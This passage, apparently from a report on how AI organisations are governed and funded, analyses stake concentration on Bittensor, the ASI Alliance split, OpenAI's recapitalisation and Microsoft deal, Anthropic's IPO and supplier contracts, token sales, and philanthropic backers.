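A few people can control a network even if its token holders vote on everything. In many networks, founders and early investors start with large allocations. The simplest test is to count how many of the largest holders are needed for a majority, a number often called the Nakamoto coefficient. The table shows this number and two other measures for the worked example, in which four holders have 30, 15, 10 and 5 tokens and forty others have 1 each.

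| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest majority | Add holdings from the largest down until they exceed half | 30 + 15 + 10 = 55, so three holders |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) | Add the squares of all the shares; 1 means a single owner | 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.129 |
| Gini coefficient | Compare holdings with an equal split; 0 is equal, and values near 1 mean a few wallets hold almost everything | 0.53 |

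Three of the 44 holders can together decide any vote that needs a simple majority. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 0.129, which means the tokens are as concentrated as if about eight people owned equal amounts (1 ÷ 0.129 ≈ 8).

The Gini coefficient can be misleading. If 400 more people open wallets and put almost nothing in them, it jumps from 0.53 to about 0.95, even though the same three holders are still the smallest group with a majority and the HHI barely changes. While a low Gini coefficient would be reassuring about equality, a high one may only mean that many people tried the network with small sums.

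Low turnout shrinks the smallest majority further. If all four large holders but only ten of the small ones vote, they use 70 tokens in total, and the two largest holders win with 45. Someone judging a network should therefore calculate the smallest majority both for all tokens and for the tokens that people usually vote with.

All three measures also count each wallet as one person. One person can own many wallets, which makes a network look more evenly spread than it is. Someone can also use a single wallet to vote with tokens that belong to thousands of customers, as cryptocurrency exchanges often do. Control, which matters more here than ownership, is then concentrated even though many people own the tokens.

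### What Bittensor's data show

Lui and Sun applied these measures to 6.7 million daily records of stake and pay on Bittensor, covering 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets then active, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. They work for FLock.io, which builds its own decentralised AI platform, so they have some interest in the result, but the data are public and others can check them.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. The richest 1% held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together reach 51% of the stake, the point at which a group can impose its scores on everyone else. The average Gini coefficient for stake was 0.98, and the average HHI was 0.138, close to the worked example's 0.129.

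The 90% figure somewhat overstates how concentrated Bittensor's stake was, because it includes miners, who do the work and may hold little stake, as well as validators, whose scores decide the rewards. Among validators alone, the richest 1% of wallets still held an average of about 65% of the stake.

Rewards were less concentrated: in the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets received about 24% of them. Lui and Sun then used correlations to test whether rewards followed stake or performance. A correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they move together exactly.

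| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They concluded that stake overwhelmingly drove rewards. This is expected for validators, because the formula pays them partly by stake. It is more troubling for miners, because a market for AI work should pay for good work. However, miners who earned a lot may have built up stake by keeping their tokens, in which case rewards drove stake. The performance scores also measure how well validators agreed about a miner, rather than the quality of the miner's work. The data are strong evidence that power was concentrated, but weaker evidence that Bittensor paid for the wrong things.

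Defenders of token networks reply that stake spreads over time, and Lui and Sun's data partly support them. Stake was less concentrated in older subnets (a correlation of −0.59 between age and HHI) and in subnets with more wallets (−0.67). But concentration levelled off after about six months at an HHI near 0.08, equivalent to about 12 equal holders. A designer can reasonably expect concentration to be worst in the first few months and to fall little after that through time alone.

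Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile, so that the top 12% of wallets would lose their extra weight. In their tests, this raised the number of wallets needed for a majority. However, a large holder could avoid the cap by dividing its tokens among several wallets. Preventing this would probably require some check on identity, which would remove some of the anonymity promised in the network's founding paper.

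Lui and Sun's data end the day before Bittensor introduced the subnets' own tokens, so the current network may be different. Gaspar, who works for the cryptocurrency broker FalconX and owns a business that sells data on subnets, gives figures for May 2026. About half of all TAO was staked on the root network, which spreads exposure across all subnets, and 21% was staked directly in subnets. The second-largest validator on the root network was Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange. In many subnets, the 20 to 50 largest holders owned most of the tokens in circulation. These figures aren't directly comparable with Lui and Sun's, but they give little reason to think that power has spread widely.

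### The halt of 2024

In July 2024, the Opentensor Foundation showed that it could stop the whole Bittensor network. Someone had uploaded a tampered version of the network's software to a public software library in May, and it stole the private keys of people who installed it. The thief began emptying wallets at 7:06 p.m. on 2 July. The foundation noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes later, and 15 minutes after that it put the validators behind a firewall, which halted all transactions. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that the thief took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million, and that the chain had been halted for around 35 hours when the article was written.

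The foundation's halt of Bittensor may well have saved other users' money, and token holders could not have voted it through in 35 minutes. But the foundation also froze the tokens of people unaffected by the theft, and it could do the same for a worse reason. A government or an investor who wanted to stop Bittensor that week would have known to approach the foundation.

Bittensor's roadmap justifies such powers as temporary. The foundation kept control to protect a young project, and it plans to hand over ledger operations, the Triumvirate's powers and rule-making together. Moving too early could be dangerous, since new operators might respond more slowly to another theft. The first of these changes is roughly a year away, according to a planning estimate in the network's documents.

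That defence would be more convincing with a deadline. Bittensor promised "community ownership over time" in 2024, but has since abolished the only body through which large stakeholders could reject proposals. A founder who needs an emergency power could set a fixed date for it to expire. Each halt could also end after, say, 72 hours unless a separate group renews it. That group would need a way to vote outside the blockchain, because a halted chain cannot record votes.

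### Covenant's departure in 2026

Dare alleged that Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, controlled the Triumvirate in practice and made changes whenever he liked. Dare also accused him of punishing Covenant by suspending its subnets' rewards, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels and timing large token sales to hurt it. Steeves had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive earlier that year, but TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* quotes him as saying "Not much will change".

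Steeves denied most of this the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports. He said that he could not suspend rewards and that he had sold some tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running. These sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

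The two accounts of the rewards conflict less than they seem to. Under the flow rule then in force, anyone who sold a subnet's tokens reduced its rewards, so Steeves could have cut Covenant's income without any special privilege, although a large holder could have cut it more than a small one. Gaspar thinks Steeves refuted many of the allegations, but the documents support Dare's more basic complaint that three foundation keys control every upgrade. The documents do not establish whether Steeves controls the people who hold those keys.

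Covenant's exit also showed that a subnet owner could sell its tokens without warning. Covenant sold all its subnet tokens as it left, and their prices fell by up to 40% almost at once, at the expense of everyone who had backed its work. TAO fell by 15% within two hours. Steeves announced the same evening that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership", so that investors could see in advance when an owner was preparing to sell. Bittensor introduced the rule in July. It was a sensible and quick response, but token holders had no vote on it.

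### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in March 2024 to join their organisations under a shared token. SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services, Fetch.ai makes software agents, and Ocean builds tools for sharing data. CUDOS, a supplier of computing power, joined later. The alliance's description on DEX Screener calls the token merger "community-approved" and presents the alliance as an independent, open-source route to artificial general intelligence.

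Different groups in the alliance decide different questions. Holders of SingularityNET's and Ocean's tokens could exchange them for Fetch.ai's token, FET, at fixed rates, or keep what they had. SingularityNET's token holders have also voted on grants to developers, while its foundation runs the organisation. Fetch.ai's blockchain weights votes by stake. Under the default settings of the software it is built on, about a third of staked tokens must take part, and a simple majority of votes for and against decides. In the worked example, the holders of 30 and 5 tokens could meet that requirement by themselves, and the larger holder would outvote the smaller.

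Members of the ASI Alliance make decisions about it as an organisation, and each member appoints directors. Ocean's foundation withdrew its directors and resigned with immediate effect in October 2025, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. The foundation said it needed independent control of how its token worked. Bùi (2025), in *Ocean Protocol Exits ASI Alliance*, also cites opposition to a single token among Ocean's community. Forkast reports that Ocean attributed its departure to pressure from Fetch.ai over converting tokens.

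Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, gave a very different account, accusing Ocean of making unauthorised and opaque transfers. According to Unchained, Bubblemaps, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that Ocean appeared to have converted 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million FET, then worth $191 million. By 14 October, nearly 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, had gone to the exchange Binance or to a private trading desk.

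Tokens are usually sent to such places to be sold, but the transfers alone do not prove that Ocean sold them or settle whether it was entitled to. Sheikh then offered a $250,000 bounty for information about who could sign for OceanDAO's wallet. Anyone could follow the tokens on a public ledger, but even he, the head of a partner organisation, did not know who controlled them.

The alliance responded more mildly in public, calling such transitions "natural in collaborative environments", according to MEXC. The members had combined their tokens but not control of their treasuries, so one member's decision could affect the price of their shared token. Before such a merger, founders could agree to name the people who sign for each treasury, release large holdings on a published schedule and require several months' notice from any member that wants to leave. A departing member would lose some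 independence, and Ocean left mainly to gain independence, but the other members' token holders would have time to react.

### Contributors without tokens

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server where volunteers set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. Anyone could join a discussion or propose a project, and the people who did the work largely decided how to do it. Influence came from skill, time and reputation, which investors could not buy outright. The group released a large collection of training text called the Pile and, in 2022, a language model with 20 billion parameters. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied much of the computing power.

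In early 2023, EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute. Its leaders wanted to employ full-time staff and take on longer projects than volunteers could manage, and an informal group can't easily hire people, sign contracts or accept large grants. Early donors included Hugging Face and the image-generator company Stability AI. Incorporation gave EleutherAI a formal leadership that donors could try to influence, a risk it had partly avoided as an informal group on a chat server. But it still published its code and models for anyone to copy, so contributors who disliked its direction could continue the work elsewhere.

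BigScience was similar in spirit but more formally organised. Hugging Face coordinated the year-long project, which began in 2021 and involved more than 1,000 researchers. In July 2022 the project released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model covering 46 human languages. Participants split into working groups responsible for subjects such as training data, model design and evaluation, and each group's members made most of its decisions.

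BigScience's grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, was enough for only one full-sized training run. The group in charge of model design could not correct a bad choice afterwards, so it first compared options on smaller models, whereas a token network might have put the choice to a vote.

The choice of languages was more a matter of values. After BigScience had chosen an initial set, any three participants who were fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select sources and guide how the project processed them. This gave a small group real power without letting it impose anything on the rest. A subnet could use a similar rule to choose which tests its validators run, for example by letting a few qualified reviewers add a safety test if they agree to maintain it.

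Neither group had a token price to protect or shareholders to repay, which made sharing decisions much easier, and neither had to decide whether to hold back a profitable product. They would be poor examples for a company that needs billions of dollars, and even at their own scale they relied on others for computers. If Google, CoreWeave or the French authorities had withdrawn their machines during a training run, the contributors could have objected but not voted on the decision.

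## Raising money from venture investors, suppliers and the stock market

BigScience could rely on a grant of computer time because it needed only one full-sized training run, but a company that keeps training larger models has to pay for computing power years in advance. Investors have given OpenAI more than $180 billion in total, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). A founder can raise such sums without giving up control by capping investors' returns, selling non-voting shares, limiting investors' board seats or selling tokens with restrictions. These methods have mostly kept investors from choosing the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they do less to limit the conditions that investors and suppliers write into contracts.

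### Capping investors' returns

OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary originally capped its investors' profits. Any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later funding rounds. The cap did not affect control rights, which the nonprofit held.

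When the nonprofit exchanged the cap for 26% of the shares, it gave up its right to everything the company paid out above the cap. If the cap were $100 billion, an invented figure, investors would get the first $100 billion the company ever paid out and the nonprofit would get the rest.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's money under the cap | Nonprofit's money with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
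| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit receives the same amount under both arrangements when the total is about $135 billion (100 ÷ 0.74), because the total minus $100 billion then equals 26% of the total. Below that the nonprofit does better with shares, but above it the cap soon becomes far more valuable.

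The better choice therefore depends on how likely an enormous success is. If the company has an 80% chance of paying out $100 billion and a 20% chance of paying out $1 trillion, the capped arrangement is worth $180 billion to the nonprofit on average, and the 26% stake about $73 billion. But under the cap, the nonprofit has an 80% chance of getting nothing. A charity that wants to make grants soon might reasonably prefer the shares, but one whose purpose is to make sure that everyone benefits from AGI has more reason to keep the cap, because it would receive the most money if AGI created enormous wealth to share.

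Shortly before the recapitalisation, Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half the shares, Transformer reports. In the example, a half share would match the cap at a total of $200 billion. The Foundation's warrant for extra shares narrows the gap between the cap and its 26% stake, but OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

A cap can also lose its value without anyone removing it. If the company in the example raises another $20 billion and lets the new investors earn ten times their money, investors together can take $300 billion before the nonprofit gets anything. The total shared between the investors and the nonprofit would then have to reach about $405 billion for the nonprofit to do as well as it would with 26% of the shares. A founder who wants a cap to last should limit the total that all investors can ever take, as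 well as the multiple in each round. But the company may then use up the limit and have nothing left to offer new investors, who will ask for the cap to be removed.

### What investors asked of OpenAI

OpenAI's investors made some of their funding conditional on a restructuring. The $6.6 billion raised in October 2024 was to turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured, reportedly within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led a round of up to $40 billion in 2025, could cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI completed its recapitalisation about two months before SoftBank's deadline, replacing capped profit shares with ordinary equity.

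Such a condition makes it expensive for a controlling body to refuse. OpenAI's nonprofit directors could not decide only whether a new structure served the mission, because a refusal would have left the company owing $6.6 billion and short of much of SoftBank's money. Transformer quotes OpenAI's argument from late 2024 that it "must" restructure, because a successful business would leave the nonprofit better funded. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it had by then accepted money on terms that helped make restructuring necessary.

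The nonprofit kept control, so investors did not get everything that OpenAI had first offered, but SoftBank still completed its investment. This suggests that investors cared more about removing the cap than about who appoints the directors, although by then they may also have judged that the nonprofit would rarely use its power.

It is hard to tell how much of the pressure came from investors and how much from OpenAI's own management. Managers negotiate funding terms, and those who want a weaker controlling body can agree to a condition that makes it costly for that body to refuse a change to its powers. They can then truthfully report that investors require the change. A charter can guard against this by requiring the controlling body's approval before the company signs any funding agreement that depends on changing that body's powers or economic rights. The rule would slow fundraising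 a little, and some investors might go elsewhere, but the controlling body could refuse before the company had spent the money.

### Microsoft's rights before and after October 2025

Microsoft never had a vote on the nonprofit's board, though it had a non-voting observer there for some months until July 2024. Its influence came from contracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* reports that Microsoft had a claim on roughly 49% of the subsidiary's profits, and describes the two companies' provisional agreement of September 2025 as essential to the restructuring. Microsoft was therefore in a position to hold up OpenAI's new structure without having a vote on it. The table compares its rights under the old agreement with those that Transformer and The Decoder describe under the new one.

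| Subject | Before October 2025 | Under the October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on profits | Reportedly about 49% | About 27% of the equity, with no cap |
| Share of revenue | Reportedly about 20% | The same, until experts verify that AGI exists |
| Use of OpenAI's models | Until OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI | Through 2032, including any AGI |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI, but an independent expert panel must verify it |
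| Supplying computing power | Right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI will buy $250 billion of cloud services |

The AGI clause used to give OpenAI a strong position against Microsoft, its largest investor, because declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to the technology. An overseer who thought AGI was too dangerous or too valuable for one company to exploit could have used the clause. Under the new agreement, an independent panel must confirm any declaration, and Microsoft keeps the models through 2032 even if the panel agrees. The panel is a fair answer to a weakness in the old clause, under which OpenAI could have declared AGI merely to escape a bad bargain. Letting Microsoft keep access after confirmation was a further concession, and it removed much of the clause's value as a safeguard.

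In return, OpenAI gained more freedom to choose its suppliers. A company that can buy computing power from several providers depends less on any one of them, but OpenAI's $250 billion commitment will tie it closely to Microsoft for years.

### Shares without votes and limits on investors

Non-voting shares are the simplest way for a company to sell a claim on its profits without giving up control. Anthropic sold such shares to its suppliers of computing power, some of which also compete with it. Voting shares would have let these suppliers vote on Anthropic's affairs.

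How well non-voting shares protect a company depends on what happens when the investor sells them. Anthropic's Class N shares generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, which makes them easier to sell, so investors will pay more for them. But the restriction then applies to particular investors rather than to the shares. That works well if a founder mainly fears interference from a cloud provider, but it only delays the problem if the founder fears the combined votes of shareholders who want higher profits. At Anthropic, the co-founders' special share limits this effect for as long as that share exists.

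Limits on board seats are weaker than they look, because investors can also influence a company through veto rights. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which come with a list of actions the company may not take without their consent. The list often includes issuing new shares that rank ahead of theirs, selling the company and changing its charter. Some of these vetoes are ordinary protections for the investors' money, but a veto over any charter amendment would also let investors block a stronger mission or a larger role for a trust. Someone checking a venture-backed company should therefore read the consent list as well as count the directors.

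A third kind of limit caps the size of an investor's stake. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements held Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%, but that each investor could waive its own cap. The caps therefore did little to protect Anthropic from either investor. Amazon owned 14.6% after the listing, so it presumably waived its cap or agreed to a new one.

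The cap on Amazon's ownership also left Amazon as a creditor of Anthropic. By October 2026 it held $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that had not converted into shares, because conversion would have taken its stake above 12%. Unlike a shareholder, a creditor can demand repayment, and Amazon could choose to recover the money by deducting it from what it owed Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

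### Anthropic's stock market listing

In the November 2026 listing, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion that investors paid, and existing shareholders who sold stock received the rest. Anthropic also sold about 313 million Class N shares privately, for $26.0 billion, to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm. They paid the same $83 a share as the public. After fees and expenses, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

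Investors in Anthropic's IPO accepted weak voting rights without a visible discount. The price was above the range the company first proposed, according to *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026). Buyers of a public offering also have little chance to negotiate. A venture firm investing several billion dollars can ask for a change to the charter, but a pension fund buying a small part of a listing must accept the charter or stay out. For a company whose shares are in demand, that makes the stock market a safer source of money than one large private investor.

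The advantage may fade after the sale. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares and reduces the value of employees' stock, so executives have reasons to care about the price even if shareholders can't dismiss them. Public investors can put pressure on executives by selling their shares, even if they have no votes.

Some of the $26 billion had already been promised. Zinner explains that Google's $10 billion purchase reduced a promise of further financing from $20 billion to $10 billion, and that AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier promise of up to $5 billion. Anthropic would have had to meet revenue targets or chip-delivery milestones to get much of that money. It now has the cash without those conditions, so selling these shares to suppliers probably made it less dependent on them in the short run.

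### What suppliers can do without votes

Google and Amazon cannot vote their large stakes in Anthropic in general elections, but they also sell it computing power under long-term contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the latest minimum payments to the three large cloud companies. The table combines these payments with the terms Zinner describes.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | How Anthropic can leave |
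|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, through July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, through April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, through May 2033 | As above, and it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in early 2027 |

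Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the capacity, although the money is due only as they deliver that capacity. Its own customers have no such obligation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little notice. The company told investors that it must gain customers and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

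The longer a board wanted to hold back a profitable model, the more pressure these bills would put on it. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which added about $117 billion. Together these could pay the year's commitments about three and a half times over, though Anthropic also has wages and other costs. Its directors could therefore afford to delay a model for six months.

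A decision to stop building larger models would be harder to afford. Even if Anthropic spent all of that cash on its roughly $900 billion of commitments, it would still need about $650 billion, which only a much bigger business could pay. The contracts' most important effect is therefore to make long restraint unaffordable, even if no supplier ever asks for anything. A controlling body that wants to keep the option of slowing down has to use its influence before the company signs. Anthropic made its financing agreements with Google and Broadcom in March 2026, just after its trust gained the right to elect most of the board and before the trust had filled its last seat.

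Suppliers have more direct leverage where their financing depends on the company's performance. Google can defer some of its remaining $10 billion if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A safety pause could cause Anthropic to miss either kind of target and go without the money just as its income fell. But the combined $25 billion is about a tenth of the cash Anthropic had after the listing, and the company told investors that it had exceeded the revenue targets in the past.

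Broadcom, by contrast, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent on the equipment it leases to Anthropic. Rijo found that the notes normally carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Each quarter's interest adds to the debt. On $10 billion of notes, Anthropic would owe about $10.9 billion after a year at the lower rate and $11.4 billion at the higher one. The difference is a noticeable penalty, but a company of Anthropic's size could bear it.

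SpaceXAI may have the most leverage over Anthropic, though it was not among the buyers in the listing. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, and SpaceXAI develops models that compete with Anthropic's. Losing a large block of computing power in three months would hurt Anthropic more than losing a few billion dollars of credit. SpaceXAI would lose payments of about $3.1 billion a month, so it is unlikely, but possible, that it would cancel for purely competitive reasons.

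Anthropic also has some leverage over its suppliers. They have built data centres for it and count on its payments, and those that own its shares would lose money if it failed. It buys from several competing providers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. These would reduce its dependence on cloud companies but add to its fixed costs. Zinner stresses that although suppliers have these contractual rights, this does not show that any of them has used the rights to pressure the company.

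Outsiders would find such pressure hard to detect. Anthropic blacked out revenue targets, capacity milestones and many prices in the contracts it published. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, of which both sides named only four. Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai appeared only in Akamai's filings. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping prices secret, and a relationship worth billions to one side may be minor to the other. Still, the people who elect the directors should have the uncensored contracts.

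A company could also write its safety powers into its supply contracts. For example, if independent directors certify that a delay is for safety reasons, the contract could extend the deadlines for revenue targets and milestones by the length of the delay. Suppliers would charge for that flexibility and would want to limit the extension so that the company could not use it to excuse poor sales. A six-month limit would probably allow enough time for further tests on a single model, and would cost the company much less than an open-ended right to stop.

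### OpenAI's plans for a listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a registration statement, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, and that a listing "may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Companies can keep this document private until 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors, so outsiders cannot yet read OpenAI's full terms.

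Sam Altman published a post alongside the announcement, arguing that a few companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). A listing would spread OpenAI's economic rights among many more people, but it would not spread control in the same way, because the Foundation would still appoint every director through OpenAI Class N.

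In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were moving too quickly. But a delay had seemed possible since June, when Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

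Later events do not fully support either explanation. By the autumn, OpenAI was seeking private money at a valuation of well over $1 trillion, so that figure alone no longer explains the wait. But the market was less favourable than Altman's answer implied. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, OpenAI had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

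OpenAI is not desperate for money, as investors committed $122 billion in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). But hesitant investors can ask for more than those competing to buy, and OpenAI has changed its structure for investors before. The terms of this round will help show whether the Foundation's powers are now settled. A condition that affected OpenAI Class N or the safety committee would be alarming even if the sum were small.

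### Selling tokens to investors

Decentralised projects can raise money by selling tokens, sometimes before the network exists. If the tokens carry votes, selling them gives away control more directly than selling non-voting shares. Projects usually fix the percentage of tokens that investors get and impose a lock-up, a period in which investors may not sell. A lock-up prevents a sudden fall in price, but it can increase investors' power if they can vote with locked tokens.

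Suppose a project creates 1 billion tokens and assigns 20% to investors, 20% to staff and 60% to users. At launch, the investors' and staff's tokens are locked, and the project releases only a quarter of the users' tokens, so users hold 150 million. If locked tokens can vote, investors have 36% of the votes in the first months (200 ÷ 550), and investors and staff together have 73%. If locked tokens cannot vote, users begin with all the votes, and the investors' share grows as their tokens unlock. Barring locked tokens from voting suits a project that wants its users in charge, but it leaves the earliest decisions to people who may have received their tokens free and have little at stake.

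Uniswap, the cryptocurrency exchange, used a similar division in 2020. It assigned about 180 million of its 1 billion tokens to investors and released them over four years. That is more than four times the 40 million votes in favour that can pass a proposal. In 2023 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz voted 15 million tokens against a plan to connect Uniswap to another blockchain through a service called Wormhole, after investing in a competitor of Wormhole. The firm lost, so a large allocation does not guarantee control when other holders vote. But the case shows that venture investors use their votes and can have outside interests in the result.

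These arrangements can begin before a company has a token on the market, as they did at Nous Research, an American company that develops open AI models and a network for training them. Fortune reported in April 2025 that the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm had led a $50 million round that valued Nous's tokens at $1 billion. If the whole sum went on tokens at that valuation, it would buy 5% of them. Later buyers cannot tell from the valuation how many votes the investors will have or when they may sell. They would need to know the full allocation, the lock-up dates and the rule on voting with locked tokens.

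Bittensor sold no tokens before its launch in 2021, which avoided the problem of venture allocations. Investors had to earn TAO or buy it from someone who had earned it, but stake still became highly concentrated. Refusing to sell tokens before launch prevents investors from getting a cheap block of votes at the start, but only a limit on voting power would stop them from buying one later.

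## Foundations and philanthropists as investors, and companies' own charitable funds

Some early backers of AI companies cared more about making AI safe than about earning a return. Charities and wealthy donors helped fund OpenAI, Anthropic and the research group EleutherAI, and one grant-maker got a seat on OpenAI's board. AI companies are now also a source of charitable money. The OpenAI Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States by assets, and Anthropic has set aside about 5% of its shares for public causes. Nearly all of that wealth is stock in the two companies, so the people who give it away have a reason to want the companies to grow.

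### Four ways to put charitable money into a company

A foundation can make a grant or invest part of its endowment, the savings that pay for its grants. A programme-related investment falls between the two, as it is a loan or share purchase made mainly for a charitable purpose. A wealthy donor can also buy shares personally.

| Route | What the funder gets back | What the funder can ask for |
|---|---|---|
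| Grant | Nothing | Reports, limits on how the recipient spends the money, sometimes a board seat |
| Programme-related investment | Repayment or shares, often on easy terms | The same, plus a lender's or shareholder's rights |
| Endowment investment | A market return | Votes, vetoes and information, as for other investors |
| Philanthropist's personal stake | A market return, to keep or give away | The same as any other investor |

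Under US tax law, programme-related investments count towards the roughly 5% of assets that a private foundation must pay out each year, and they are exempt from the 20% limit on its holdings of a company's voting stock. But profit cannot be a significant purpose of the investment, and one test is whether investors who cared only about profit would have accepted the same terms. Such investors plainly would accept the terms at a leading AI company, so this route better suits investment in a small firm that builds safety tests.

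### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, took charge of overseeing safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) stresses that the grant was not an investment and brought no equity. Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership after OpenAI asked about money for safety research, and expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money.

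Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also planned to check each year whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, but little about any findings has become public. Karnofsky had one vote on the board, and he was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A grant-maker has the most bargaining power before it pays, because afterwards it has no shares to vote and can keep a board seat only if the other directors agree.

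Open Philanthropy disclosed unusually close personal ties to the grant's recipient. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising partners, so OpenAI employees may have helped recommend their own employer. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis co-founded Anthropic. Few people understood the field well in 2017, and a funder with no ties to it might have chosen badly, but Open Philanthropy could still have asked someone unconnected to OpenAI to make the final decision.

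Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, the grant's benefit to it was Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement was probably valuable, but so was the money. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in total donations as a nonprofit, so this grant made up nearly a quarter of them.

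Open Philanthropy was wary of paying too large a share of any organisation's costs. The recipient may come to answer mainly to that one funder, with nobody else to balance its advice, and if the funder holds back its advice, the recipient may answer to nobody. A founder who accepts such a grant can reduce the problem by finding a second large donor with different views.

### Tallinn, FTX and a bankruptcy sale

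Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also finances AI safety charities, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists him among the company's notable investors, along with Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The documents for Tallinn's round included the committee that later became the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). He therefore helped fund Anthropic on terms that would eventually take the board majority away from investors. An investor who cared only about returns might have refused those terms or asked for a lower price.

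Tallinn's stake in Anthropic gives him a conflict of interest outside the company. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which grades Anthropic and its rivals on safety, and he gives money to groups that comment on these companies. This doesn't show that he has influenced a grade, but anyone who relies on the grades should know about his stake.

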